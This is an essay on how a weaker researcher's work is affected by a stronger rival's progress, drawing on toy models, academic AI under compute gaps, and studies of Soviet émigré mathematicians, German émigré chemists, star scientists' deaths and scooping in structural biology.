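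Landy's run could still be an effect of Bannister's. He had run the mile in about 4:02 several times since late 1952, and then suddenly ran it some four seconds faster. But he had also gone to Finland for faster tracks and stronger opponents, and Chataway was chasing him in that race. The American Wes Santee, who was about as fast as Landy before 1954, ran 4:00.5 in 1955 but never broke four minutes, even though he knew Bannister had.

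Bannister's run also removed less doubt than the story implies. Gunder Hägg had run 4:01.4 in 1945, so breaking four minutes required improving the record by less than 1%. Runners had good reason to expect that somebody would do it soon. Before 1945, physicists had disagreed about whether an atomic bomb was practical, so they learned much more from Hiroshima than Landy did from Bannister.

Knowing that her rival has proved the conjecture would make it easier for Lena to prove it too, but a second proof is worth much less than the first. The Soviet Union did not have this problem, because an American bomb was no substitute for a Soviet one. So the news that something is possible helps a researcher most when the person who did it is keeping his work to himself, or when it suggests that a neighbouring problem is also within reach. If Lena's rival has solved the three-dimensional case and the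 same obstacle blocked the four-dimensional case, she has a better reason to try that one.

### Examples

A worked solution is useful even to people who will never need the answer. Lena may have no interest in her rival's theorem but notice that he got past a difficulty by counting the same objects in two ways, and that her own problem contains a similar difficulty. She could not have learned this just from hearing that he had proved the theorem.

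What a researcher gains from a stronger researcher's progress depends on how much the stronger one reveals. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) surveys the ways true information can cause harm, and its distinctions apply equally to information that helps. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, such as using fission to make a bomb. The bare fact that someone has succeeded is less specific than either.

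If Lena hasn't begun and learns only that one of the ten approaches works, she will need five and a half years on average to finish the right one. If she learns the general idea, she can start with the right approach and finish in a year. If she has the details, she may need only a week to follow them. A company that announces a result but withholds the method gives its competitors the least useful of these three kinds of information, though that may be enough to get them started.

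*Types of information hazards*, a list of Bostrom's definitions on the Effective Altruism Forum, also includes the attention hazard, which arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already known. This attention can be helpful too. A stronger researcher who takes up a neglected method may lead Lena to reread a paper she had ignored for years. But others will reread it too, and a famous name can draw many researchers to a neglected problem within months.

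A case from number theory shows how much someone outside the leading group can gain from other people's progress. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım came close to proving that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within some fixed distance of each other. Their method would have worked if mathematicians had known slightly more about how evenly the primes are spread. Leading specialists tried to prove what was needed and could not. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved a weaker statement that was still strong enough, and obtained a distance of 70 million.

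Zhang had the advantage of starting from the specialists' near miss, and without it he might not have known which missing piece to look for. They then built on his work. Within months a group that Tao had organised online reduced the distance to 4,680, and James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, reached 600 by a different route. Before 2013, a believer in displacement would have told Zhang not to try, because the best people in the field couldn't find the missing piece.

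That advice might still have been sensible. Zhang is famous because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who read the same paper and spent years on the same gap without success. His case shows that an outsider can use the leaders' work to do what they couldn't, but not how likely that is.

Published examples also leave a lot out. A mathematician normally publishes the proof that worked and omits the failed attempts, so the reader learns what to do but not how anyone thought of it. An example without explanation can still teach a great deal, as Go players have found by studying the moves of computer programs. But if everyone learns from the same successful paper, they may all try the same method on the next problem and get stuck in the same place.

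### A problem in two stages

Suppose a new treatment needs two stages of research, first to find out how a disease damages cells and then to find a drug that prevents the damage. Each stage would take Lena exactly 10 years and her rival exactly 2.

Working alone, Lena would finish after 20 years. If her rival publishes stage one after 2 years and moves on to another disease, she can begin stage two immediately and finish after 12 years in total. Patients get the treatment eight years earlier than if he had never worked on the problem.

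Each year of her own work also achieves more. Suppose the treatment is worth 100 to patients and stage one alone is worth nothing. Working alone, she would take 20 years to produce the treatment, or 5 a year. With stage one already published, she would take 10 years, or 10 a year. If nobody else would have taken up stage two, the full 100 is her contribution. This answers the worry that the friend's appeal to good news did not address.

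The argument works because the value comes at the end. If each stage were worth 50 by itself, Lena would produce 5 a year with or without her rival. To make her more productive, his progress would also have to speed up her stage two, for instance by giving her cells to test drugs on.

If the rival stays for stage two, the two of them compete again, and he finishes it after four years, eight years before she could. If the race involves chance, her prospects at stage two would be the same as in the race for the conjecture. So whether his progress helps or displaces her depends largely on what he does next.

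You have the most to gain from building on a stronger researcher's progress when the value lies in stage two, but that is also when he has the most reason to stay. He is more likely to move on if the remaining work is valuable but brings little credit, or if, like Hamming's great scientists, he has plenty of other problems in mind.

Even if he leaves, she gains nothing unless he discloses his results and she can use them. The table shows how much these two conditions affect her gain in the example.

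| What happens | When Lena finishes stage two |
|---|---|
| She has no rival | 20 years |
| He finishes stage one, publishes nothing and leaves | 20 years |
| He publishes and leaves, and she can use his result at once | 12 years |
| He publishes and leaves, but she needs 3 years of study before she can use it | 15 years |
| The same, but she did 2 of the 3 years of study while he was working | 13 years |
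| He publishes and stays | 12 years, but he finishes after 4 |

Rivals vary in how much they disclose. One can publish a paper but withhold the cells, or patent the mouse and charge for it. He may also reveal more than he meant to, as AI companies do when competitors copy their leading models. The system of scientific priority gives Lena little credit if she loses the race, but it also helps her, because the winner has to publish how he did it in order to claim priority.

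### Being able to use it

Economists of innovation have long thought about what the three years of study in the table represent. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related things. For example, a chemist reading a competitor's patent can notice that one step is new, but a lawyer with no training in chemistry would probably miss it.

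Much of this knowledge comes from doing research. Cohen and Levinthal built their argument partly on earlier studies, which found that firms with their own research and development were better at using outside information. They argued that a firm's research both produces new results and keeps the firm able to understand other people's. A firm that closed its laboratory because its competitors published everything might soon be unable to understand their work.

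This reduces what Lena loses if she comes second. Suppose she spends two years on stage one and her rival finishes first. In the simple race, she has wasted those two years. But if she has learned which measurements are reliable and why the obvious drug targets fail, she may understand his paper in a month, where a newcomer would need years. That would mean finishing after about 12 years instead of 15.

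This is a reason to do some research in the area, but not necessarily to compete on the same problem. Lena could learn as much from a neighbouring question where nobody is ahead of her, and she would have a result of her own. People also learn less from a failed attempt the longer it goes on. The first six months on a problem may be very useful preparation for somebody else's solution, but the ninth year probably isn't.

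The evidence also comes from comparing firms that do research with firms that don't. Firms with able technical staff tend both to do more research and to make better use of what they read, so doing research may not be the cause of the better use. The claim that doing research helps you use other people's results seems more secure for individuals, because the only known way to become good at reading proofs is to try proving things.

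Cohen and Levinthal also argued that a firm that doesn't invest in an area early may lose the chance to build up skill there later, because it won't recognise which new developments matter. If that holds for people, Lena can't count on leaving the field for ten years and then picking up the building blocks her rival has produced. She would have to follow the subject closely enough to know what they were for.

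Absorptive capacity also favours stronger researchers. If using other people's results depends on what one already knows, the rival will get more out of Lena's papers than she gets out of his, and open publication may widen the gap between them. This is bad for her credit but may be very good for her contribution, because he can take a lemma that would have taken her five years to exploit and make it part of a finished treatment within a year.

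## The third view: do the work the stronger researcher leaves undone

If Lena's rival can turn one of her lemmas into a finished treatment within a year, she might do better to give him lemmas than to race him. His time is limited, so he must leave some useful work undone.

The simplest option is to help the stronger researcher. For example, a programmer can turn a statistician's methods into software that other people can run. The programmer needn't be great at programming or know much statistics to save the statistician from writing the code. A weaker researcher can also look for gaps in the same topic, and the quickest way to find them may be to ask the people who lead it. Or she can move to a topic where her skills count for more, as some American mathematicians did after Soviet mathematicians arrived in the 1990s. Someone who believes in displacement would also tell her to move, but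 because they think her work is worth nearly nothing where she is. On the third view, the reason to move is just that her work would be worth more elsewhere.

### Proofs and experiments

Suppose Anna can produce 10 proofs or 5 experiments in a year, while Ben can produce 2 proofs or 4 experiments. Anna is better at both tasks. A result needs one proof and one experiment.

Anna needs 0.1 years for a proof and 0.2 years for an experiment, so on her own she finishes a result in 0.3 years and produces about 3.3 a year. Ben needs 0.75 years for a result and produces about 1.3 a year. Working separately, they produce about 4.7 results a year in total.

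Now suppose they divide the work. Ben does only experiments and completes 4. Anna spends 60% of her year on 6 proofs and the other 40% on 2 experiments. Together they have 6 proofs and 6 experiments, which make 6 results.

They gain because Anna gives up 2 proofs for each experiment she does, while Ben gives up only half a proof. Ben therefore has the comparative advantage in experiments, even though Anna does them faster. If he could do only 1 experiment a year, he would be a fifth as fast as Anna at both tasks and have no comparative advantage in either. They would then produce 4 results whether or not they divided the work. So it helps Ben that his relative strengths differ from Anna's.

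Ben's work adds 2.7 results to the 3.3 that Anna would produce alone. Without Anna, he would produce 1.3. Her presence doubles his contribution even though she gives him no tools and teaches him nothing, and to that extent the third view supports the building-blocks argument. But Ben should still leave if he could produce the equivalent of 3 results a year on another topic.

He should also ask who got there before him. The table shows what happens if more people exactly like Ben join Anna.

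| Helpers | Results a year | Added by the last helper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

With three helpers, Anna already spends the whole year on proofs, and the third helper has to prove some things himself. A fourth helper adds only what he would have produced alone. A latecomer to a strong group may therefore gain nothing from its leader's strength, and he has more reason than Ben had to look for another topic.

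Disagreement over credit can make the arrangement fail even when Anna and Ben produce more together than apart. If they split credit for the 6 results equally, Anna gets 3, less than the 3.3 she had alone. Both gain from working together only if her share is between 3.3 and 4.7. Ben may find it hard to accept the smaller share after doing two thirds of the experiments.

The whole argument needs Anna's time to be scarce, which may not be true of an AI system that can run in many copies.

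### What help costs

So far the example has assumed that Ben takes none of Anna's time. In practice she must explain what she needs, check his experiments and deal with his mistakes. Each tenth of her year spent on this reduces their combined output by a third of a result. If supervision takes 40% of her year, they produce 4.7 results, as many as they would have produced working separately.

Anna may still supervise Ben for longer than she should. Supervision would have to take 70% of her year before their joint output fell to the 3.3 results she produces alone. Between 40% and 70%, their joint output exceeds what she produces alone, so she can conclude that Ben is helping, even though he would help more by working on his own.

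Supervision usually takes the most time at the start. If it takes 60% of Anna's first year with Ben, they produce 4 results, 0.7 fewer than they would working apart. If it then falls to 10%, they produce 5.7 a year, 1 more than they would apart, and they make up the loss eight months into the second year. So a supervisor can reasonably accept a beginner who needs this much supervision at first but will stay for four years, and refuse one who will stay only for a summer.

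The time supervision takes may explain how a field can have both too many applicants and too few workers. In *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, a post on LessWrong, a writer describes leaving a job in cybersecurity in autumn 2022 to retrain for AI safety research, two months before ChatGPT made the subject famous. Organisations that turned the writer down usually mentioned 400 to 700 applications per job. Yet the writer estimated that fewer than 1,000 people, and perhaps as few as 300, worked full-time on AI safety. Commenters blamed shortages of money, mentors and people able to manage new staff. These are impressions from people inside the field, but they fit the arithmetic, since another willing Ben is no use if every Anna already spends 40% of her year on supervision.

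The writer got two pieces of advice that follow from the third view. A commenter who worked on AI policy said that the field looked crowded only from a distance, and that many very important questions had fewer than five people seriously working on them. Another suggested going back to security and protecting AI models from theft, because few people who cared about AI safety knew much about security. That would have given the writer a comparative advantage, since the old career would have counted as a qualification instead of a delay. The writer would still have needed a salary, though, and there may be no funding for a question that nobody is studying.

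Some kinds of help need almost no supervision. A student can take careful notes at a conference and send them round, or compile an annotated bibliography that saves twenty people a week each. Someone with no research ability could pay Anna's rent or cook her meals. But taken this far, the argument credits too many people, since even the person who sells Anna her coffee frees her to do mathematics. He adds almost nothing, because she could buy coffee next door. Ben should likewise ask whether somebody equally good would do his experiments if he didn't.

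Working under someone cleverer can also lower Ben's morale, especially if he has little control over his own work. If he loses heart and does 2 experiments a year instead of 4, he and Anna produce 4.7 results, which eliminates the gain from working together even before counting the time she spends supervising him. Giving Ben full charge of the experiments may prevent this, but giving him errands probably won't.

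### A different mind

Ben was useful to Anna because his skills differed from hers. He might also be useful because he thinks differently than she does, even if they both work on the whole problem.

Suppose Anna has a 40% chance of solving a problem. An exact copy of her would try the same idea and make the same mistake, so adding the copy would leave the chance at 40%. Ben has only a 20% chance, but his approach is unrelated to hers. The chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so adding Ben raises the chance of a solution to 52%.

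A real second expert is not an exact copy. If another researcher as strong as Anna worked independently of her, the chance of a solution would rise to 64%, and the second expert would add twice as much as Ben. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the two experts share blind spots, in which case they succeed or fail together. The second expert then adds 12 percentage points on average, the same as Ben. For people who trained in the same group and read the same papers, the chance of shared blind spots may well be higher than 50%.

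This applies to problems that need an idea. When the work consists of many similar pieces, such as measuring ten thousand samples, copies are very useful because each can take a different piece. The argument also depends on Ben's approach really having a 20% chance of success. Most approaches that nobody else is trying are unpopular because they don't work, and an unusual method with a 1% chance of success adds only 0.6 points to Anna's 40%.

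Machine translation offers examples of both outcomes. In the 2000s, the leading systems looked up phrases in large tables and used statistics to choose between them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recounts that a few researchers were already trying neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. One group built them into a translation system in 2006. The idea took almost a decade to catch on, but neural systems then took over the field's annual competitions within two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016. Over the same period, other researchers tried to improve translation by giving systems explicit knowledge of grammar and meaning. Their work was just as different from the majority's, but it led to no lasting inventions.

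### Academics with too few computers

University AI researchers have had to apply these arguments to themselves, because their stronger rival is often a company with far more computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's release, Togelius and Yannakakis listed survival strategies for them in *Choose Your Weapon* (2023). They wrote that a good desktop computer and an internet connection had been enough to compete with anyone ten years earlier, but that a professor whose topic now attracted a company like OpenAI would feel like the owner of a village shop when Walmart opens next door.

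They considered competing directly but found two obstacles, money and the demands of an academic career. A recent system that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft had needed 720 graphics processors for 9 days, at a cost of a few hundred thousand dollars for a single successful run. A university group might find $50,000, but it would also have to pay for the failed runs. A doctoral student also needs several papers as first author, but a large project may occupy a whole team for years and produce one paper with one first author.

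Most of their other strategies amount to doing something different, and they gave the drawbacks of each.

| Strategy | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Show that a method works on a small "toy" problem | Less publicity and perhaps less funding; language is hard to scale down |
| Adapt a large model that a company has released | Often works badly if the new task is unlike the original training |
| Analyse released models, or find ways to break them | May not lead directly to new capabilities, and may not appeal |
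| Build small models for everyday devices | Small models can only do so much |
| Apply AI in a field that companies neglect | The big conferences may reject the papers |
| Choose a problem that hardly anyone values yet | Risky and possibly lonely |
| Start a company | Most start-ups develop products and do little research |
| Join or work with a large laboratory | The laboratory may not allow publication |

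Adapting and analysing models are building-block strategies because they use what the richer laboratory has made, and they work only as long as companies keep releasing models. A believer in displacement would recommend moving to a neglected field or an unfashionable problem. Togelius and Yannakakis had mostly done this, by working on AI for video games, and both had become tenured professors fairly quickly. They said so openly, but the advice still comes from two people for whom it worked.

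They used the term "comparative advantage" for the freedom of small academic teams to try things that shouldn't work. A company loses money on a failed project, whereas an academic can learn from one and perhaps publish it. Companies also avoid research that might embarrass them. One of the two had helped build a writing aid based on the assumption that its users wanted to sound like Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd erotic satire. The two guessed that Google or Amazon would never have cleared it for publication. But they complained that grants go to safe work on popular topics. An academic who needs a grant to get promoted can't make much use of the freedom to fail, so they urged universities to stop making grants a condition of promotion.

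Saphra and colleagues addressed researchers who care about exactly the problems that large language models handle well and do not want to change topics. Advice to study something else does not help them. The paper draws on an earlier shock, in 2005, when Franz Och, who had helped invent the leading methods of machine translation before joining Google, presented his results at a conference. Using over a thousand processor cores, he showed that his system grew more accurate as it trained on more text, up to more than a trillion words. One of the paper's authors was in the audience and remembered established academics fearing for their grant applications and doctoral students for their theses.

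Large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for several years. Then in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly, using KenLM, a program that let large language models run with much less computing power. Computers and free software had improved in the meantime. The companies had also slowed down, because each further step in accuracy meant doubling the training text, and they looked for quicker gains elsewhere. As with Lena's rival and the two-stage treatment, it mattered a great deal that the leaders moved on.

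This is encouraging only if the leader slows down again. Suppose the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years. After eight years a university group can do 16 times as much computing, enough to close a 16-fold gap if the company's computing has not grown. But if the company has doubled its computing every year, it can do 256 times as much as before, and the gap has grown from 16-fold to 256-fold. Saphra and colleagues acknowledged that the computation behind large language models was already growing much faster than hardware was improving. They put their hopes in shared public projects and more efficient methods, and pointed out that BERT, a language model once too expensive for many small laboratories, now ran on an ordinary laptop. But being able to run a formerly leading model does not necessarily bring a laboratory any closer to running the current one.

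Their other suggestions depend less on catching up. Machine translation was still impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages because there was too little text to learn from. Extra computers would not supply more text, but local linguists might. Another suggestion was to work on measuring the quality of a system's output, which gets harder as the remaining mistakes become subtler. A good measure also helps the richest laboratory, whose engineers can train systems to score well on it, so the weaker researcher provides something the stronger one needs and has not managed to buy.

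Even so, gap-filling has disappointed people before. Translation researchers in the 2000s often developed methods on small collections of text and hoped the methods would also work on large ones. Google tested the promising ones at full scale, but its statistical system still relied on a table of phrases until it was retired.

In April 2025, Quanta Magazine (2025) published an oral history of how ChatGPT affected research on language, featuring 19 past and current researchers, according to the Simons Foundation's *New Series From Quanta Magazine Explores AI’s Impact on Science* (2025). The linguist Christopher Potts said that something very significant had happened to the field, "And also to people." Liam Dugan recalled that the field had split into sides before ChatGPT came out. Some researchers distrusted language models, while others, whom he brushed off at the time, thought that making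 them bigger would lead to general intelligence. The interviews record how the shock felt, but 19 people can't show how many others left or what happened to those who changed topic.

Universities as a whole kept working on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 papers on these models from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 institutions in industry. That is an average of 7.9 papers per academic institution and 8.7 per industrial one, but the output was very uneven. Google and Microsoft published the most, followed by Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford, so part of the academic total comes from well-funded universities. The totals also don't distinguish papers that train a new model from papers that analyse somebody else's, so they can't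 show which of the strategies lasted.

Analysis has the best claim to have done so, though the evidence is thin. In September 2025, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (Brubaker, 2025) described interpretability, the study of how models work inside, as a growing field. Naomi Saphra, the first author of the paper on the 2005 shock, had worked in it for over a decade and was due to join Boston University in 2026. Her career shows that someone could stay in this niche and prosper, but she started long before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that a person who fled there in 2023 would have done as well.

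A niche may also become popular. When Togelius and Yannakakis began working on programs that generate game content automatically, hardly anyone else was interested. About fifteen years later, mainstream AI researchers were using the idea to train systems to handle unfamiliar situations. Their choice of problem had proved worthwhile, and anyone who had worked on it since the beginning could now expect stronger competition but had a fifteen-year head start.

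## What happened when stronger researchers arrived, died or published first

The displacement and building-blocks arguments differ on whether the people already in a field achieve less or more after a strong researcher joins it. Economists can roughly measure this, but not by simply comparing fields with and without famous members, because strong researchers tend to choose fields that are already doing well. Economists have therefore looked for events unconnected with the research, such as the fall of a government or an early death, that suddenly added or removed strong researchers.

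### Soviet mathematicians in America

More than 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union after it collapsed, and 336 of them settled in the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) examines what happened to the Americans they joined. Between 1992 and 2008 the newcomers published an average of 27 papers each, against about 7 for Americans who had been active before 1990.

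The study relies on the isolation of Soviet mathematics. For decades the Soviet authorities had opened mathematicians' letters and restricted their travel, and the two countries had come to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American one on statistics. So after 1992 some American mathematicians suddenly had many new competitors while others had hardly any, and the second group could serve as a comparison for the first.

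Borjas and Doran measured each American mathematician's overlap with Soviet mathematics by comparing the fields of that person's pre-1990 papers with the fields of all Soviet papers. One of their measures was a correlation, which is 1 if the two patterns match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. They checked whether output changed more after 1992 for Americans with more overlap, allowing for each person's usual output and years of experience.

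American mathematicians whose interests were closer to those of the Soviets published less after the Soviets arrived. A correlation of 1 instead of 0 between an American's interests and the Soviet pattern went with 0.13 fewer papers a year, or 2.2 fewer over 17 years. Borjas and Doran compare this with the average of 6.8 papers and conclude that output fell by around a third. But that applies only to the extreme case of someone whose interests matched the Soviet pattern exactly. Among the ten Americans who had published most, the highest correlation was 0.63, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers over the same period.

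They also used each group's record up to 1991 to predict how many papers it would publish each year from 1992 to 1999.

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans with most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| All these Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| All these Americans and the émigrés | 9,482 | 9,245 |

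The Americans whose work overlapped most with the émigrés' published 21% less than predicted. The émigrés' papers filled most of the gap in the total, but the total did not grow, although a believer in building blocks would have hoped it would. Over the longer period to 2008, using a different method of prediction, the most exposed group still published 14% less than predicted, while Americans as a whole published only 2% less, which could be chance. So the evidence for a loss to the exposed group is much firmer than for a loss to American mathematicians in general.

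Borjas and Doran tested whether a few brilliant papers inspired by Soviet ideas made up for the many ordinary ones that were never written. They counted "home runs", papers among the most cited of their year. In the most exposed quarter, the number of papers in the top 10% fell by nearly a fifth, and the number in the top 5% fell by about 15%. Papers in the top 1% were too rare to show a clear change.

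Young mathematicians suffered most. A correlation of 1 instead of 0 raised the rate at which Americans stopped publishing by about half, but it roughly tripled the rate for those in the first ten years of their careers. The records show only the date of each person's last publication, so they don't reveal whether someone lost interest or had every paper rejected. Younger mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to move if their department later hired an émigré, while older ones were no more likely to move than before.

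People who moved from departments that hired émigrés went to institutions that had published 91% fewer papers. This figure probably exaggerates the harm, because the comparison did not adjust for where people started. The émigrés often went to elite departments, and anyone who leaves an elite department will probably go to a lesser one.

### The building blocks arrived too

The Americans did learn from the émigrés. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. The Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin was able to help because Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. The share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even for Soviet papers from before the collapse, the share was about 40% higher than its earlier trend implied.

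Students with an émigré supervisor went on to publish about 0.2 more papers a year than other students at the same institution, though good students may have sought out the émigrés. But only about 3% of students had such a supervisor. Students of Americans who worked on topics similar to the Soviets' published less than before, and Borjas and Doran roughly estimate that the total loss was about five times the gain.

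Working with an émigré seems to have protected people. Among the most exposed Americans, those who wrote a paper with an émigré produced as many home runs as before, while the rest produced about a fifth fewer. But these co-authors were only about 6% of the exposed group, and they might have coped anyway, since an émigré with a choice of collaborators had no reason to pick someone who was struggling.

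The Soviet mathematicians brought useful ideas, but most of the people best placed to use them still did worse. Borjas and Doran attribute this largely to scarce jobs and journal space. Between 1990 and 1994, full-time posts in mathematics departments that awarded doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the leading departments they fell. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American mathematics, and all of them refused.

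A comparison between countries supports this explanation. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, mathematicians with Soviet-like interests lost more where émigrés made up a larger share of the profession and where mathematicians published in the same journals as foreigners. But ten countries is a small sample, and the two factors explained much less of the variation when Borjas and Doran added sixteen smaller countries.

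Counting papers may also overstate the harm from displacement. If a journal prints 50 papers a year and an émigré writes one of them, it has to leave out someone else's, however much everyone has learned. The author of the rejected paper loses credit, but readers may have gained a better theorem. Borjas and Doran found that total citations rose slightly once they included the émigrés, but the rise could have been chance. They also warned that a modest theorem that never appears might have been the foundation for an important one.

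In a second paper, *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran followed mathematicians who changed subject and found that Americans moved away from the fields that received many émigrés. They took this as a sign that crowding in those fields outweighed the benefit of having so many experts nearby. But the moves are better evidence about careers than about where a person could contribute most, because a mathematician might leave a field that had no jobs even if it was more interesting than ever.

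### German chemists and American patents

An earlier wave of refugees seems to have had the opposite effect. After the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists in 1933, many went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared American patents in the émigré chemists' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

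The émigrés might have gone to America because their fields were already thriving there. So the three economists also looked at the fields of all the chemists the Nazis dismissed, wherever they ended up, and again found a substantial increase.

This result is closer to the one for mathematicians than it first appears, because both studies found little benefit to people already in the field. Most of the extra patents came from people new to the émigrés' fields, and inventors who had already worked there did not become more productive. The mathematics study could not have found a similar increase from newcomers, because its totals included only the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990. The result for chemists is therefore more encouraging for a newcomer choosing a subject than for Lena, if she has already spent ten years on hers.

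But the established mathematicians lost ground, while the established chemists apparently did not. A likely reason is that American industrial laboratories were growing in the 1930s and the number of patents was not fixed. Suppose a field has 100 posts, and each holder writes 2 papers a year. Ten émigrés arrive who write 4 each, and their ideas make everyone else 5% more productive. If there are still only 100 posts, ten of the original researchers lose theirs and stop publishing, and the original group's output falls from 200 papers a year to 189. If employers create ten new posts instead, it rises to 210.

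The émigrés' ideas are equally useful in both cases, and everyone who keeps a post becomes more productive. But an economist who counted only the original group's papers would report displacement in the first case and a building-blocks effect in the second.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The two studies also differ in period, subject and measure, and chemists can patent practical inventions, which mathematicians can't do with theorems. Mathematicians might have fared differently in the 1990s if they had been able to sell theorems to a growing industry.

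### When a leading scientist dies

Early deaths allow the reverse test, because if a strong researcher was holding others back, the others should do better after that person dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research.

The three economists divided the scientists' work into very small subfields. They took each paper from a scientist's last five years on which the scientist was last author, the place that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. For each one, they used a program to find articles on similar topics from their titles, abstracts and keywords. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and so 12 subfields. One, which began with a paper on how yeast forms spores, contained 72 related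 articles.

This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist. The economists compared these with 31,142 subfields built around living scientists of similar age, starting from papers in the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths. The economists left out the leading scientists' own papers, so the count would not fall just because one author had died.

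After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The co-authors had written about 11% of the papers. So in a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, theirs would fall from 11 to about 9 and other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The measured total rose by about 5%, though that increase could be due to chance.

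The growth came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, whereas the displacement argument would lead us to expect the dead scientist's closest competitors to benefit most. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on research from elsewhere, and often did not cite the dead scientist. Judged by citations, their work was also good. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% for their year rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

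Azoulay and colleagues suggest that these outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge someone so famous. The leading scientists probably hadn't kept them out by controlling grants and journals, because in the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. Papers by non-collaborators also rose more after the deaths of more eminent scientists, by 13% in the subfields of those with above-average citations and by only 4%, which could be chance, in the others.

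If so, the outsiders were acting on something like the displacement argument, though they weren't necessarily right to. They wrote highly cited papers when they came in, which suggests that at least some had underestimated what they could add. But we can't tell whether those papers would have done as well if the famous scientist had been alive to criticise them or publish the same findings first. The largest growth came in subfields where the dead scientist's own work had already been losing momentum, so the outsiders may also have arrived at a good time.

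The outsiders also did not publish more in total. They wrote more in the dead scientist's subfield and less elsewhere, so other subfields lost some of the work that this one gained. When famous scientists frighten people away from a subfield, the work those people do elsewhere may be just as useful.

Most people had not been frightened away. Even before the deaths, papers without an identified former co-author of the star made up 89% of the output in these subfields. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the economists could identify only co-authors with posts in American medical schools or grants from the National Institutes of Health, and could have missed some abroad. Still, many scientists were working in a star's subfield without collaborating with the star.

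The findings may not carry over to other kinds of research. A particle physicist can't start work in a new subfield without access to an accelerator, and the people who already run it will probably decide who takes over. A mathematician needs much less equipment and could in principle start immediately, though learning the subject might take years.

### Students, colleagues and co-authors

Co-authors' papers might have fallen because the co-authors moved to other topics, rather than because they lost a source of help. An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), followed the co-authors themselves after 112 leading life scientists died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

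The loss was greatest for co-authors whose separate work was on similar topics. The mathematicians, by contrast, were harmed when strong people with similar interests arrived. If Lena's interests match her rival's, he may be the person who could harm her most as a competitor and help her most as a co-author. We can't tell from the deaths how often someone in her position could become a co-author.

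The Nazi dismissals also removed strong researchers from German universities, though some departments lost many professors and others none. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study doctoral students in mathematics, and found that they did worse when their department had lost its best professors. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who lost strong colleagues in their department published about as much as before.

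So having a great scientist in the same department may do little for an established researcher, even if having one as a supervisor does a lot for a student. But Waldinger could also have found no effect because two opposite effects roughly cancelled out. A professor who loses a brilliant colleague may miss his advice but find it easier to get grants, equipment and good students. In that case, both arguments would be partly right. Conditions for science in Germany were also unusual at the time, and the result might be different in a quiet department in peacetime.

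Together with the evidence from researchers' deaths, these results suggest that the advice to work near strong people is incomplete. Lena would probably gain more from writing one paper with a leading mathematician than from working next door to one for ten years.

### Coming second

In Lena's race, the winner took all the credit. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested how realistic this is in *Scooped!*, a study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These scientists normally deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The archive keeps the details confidential until release but records the dates, so Hill and Stein could find pairs of teams that had independently worked on the same structure and compare the team that came first with the one that came second.

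The second team was only 2% or 3% less likely to publish its paper, but the paper was about 18% less likely to appear in a leading journal and received about a fifth fewer citations. Losing did a little harm to careers. Structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a considerably larger penalty.

This greatly changes the argument about credit. Lena had a one-in-six chance of being first. If the loser gets nothing, her expected credit is 1/6, or 0.17, of what a winner gets. If the loser gets four fifths as much as the winner, it is 1/6 + (5/6 × 4/5), or 0.83. Compared with a certain win, her rival's speed then reduces her expected credit by about a sixth instead of five sixths.

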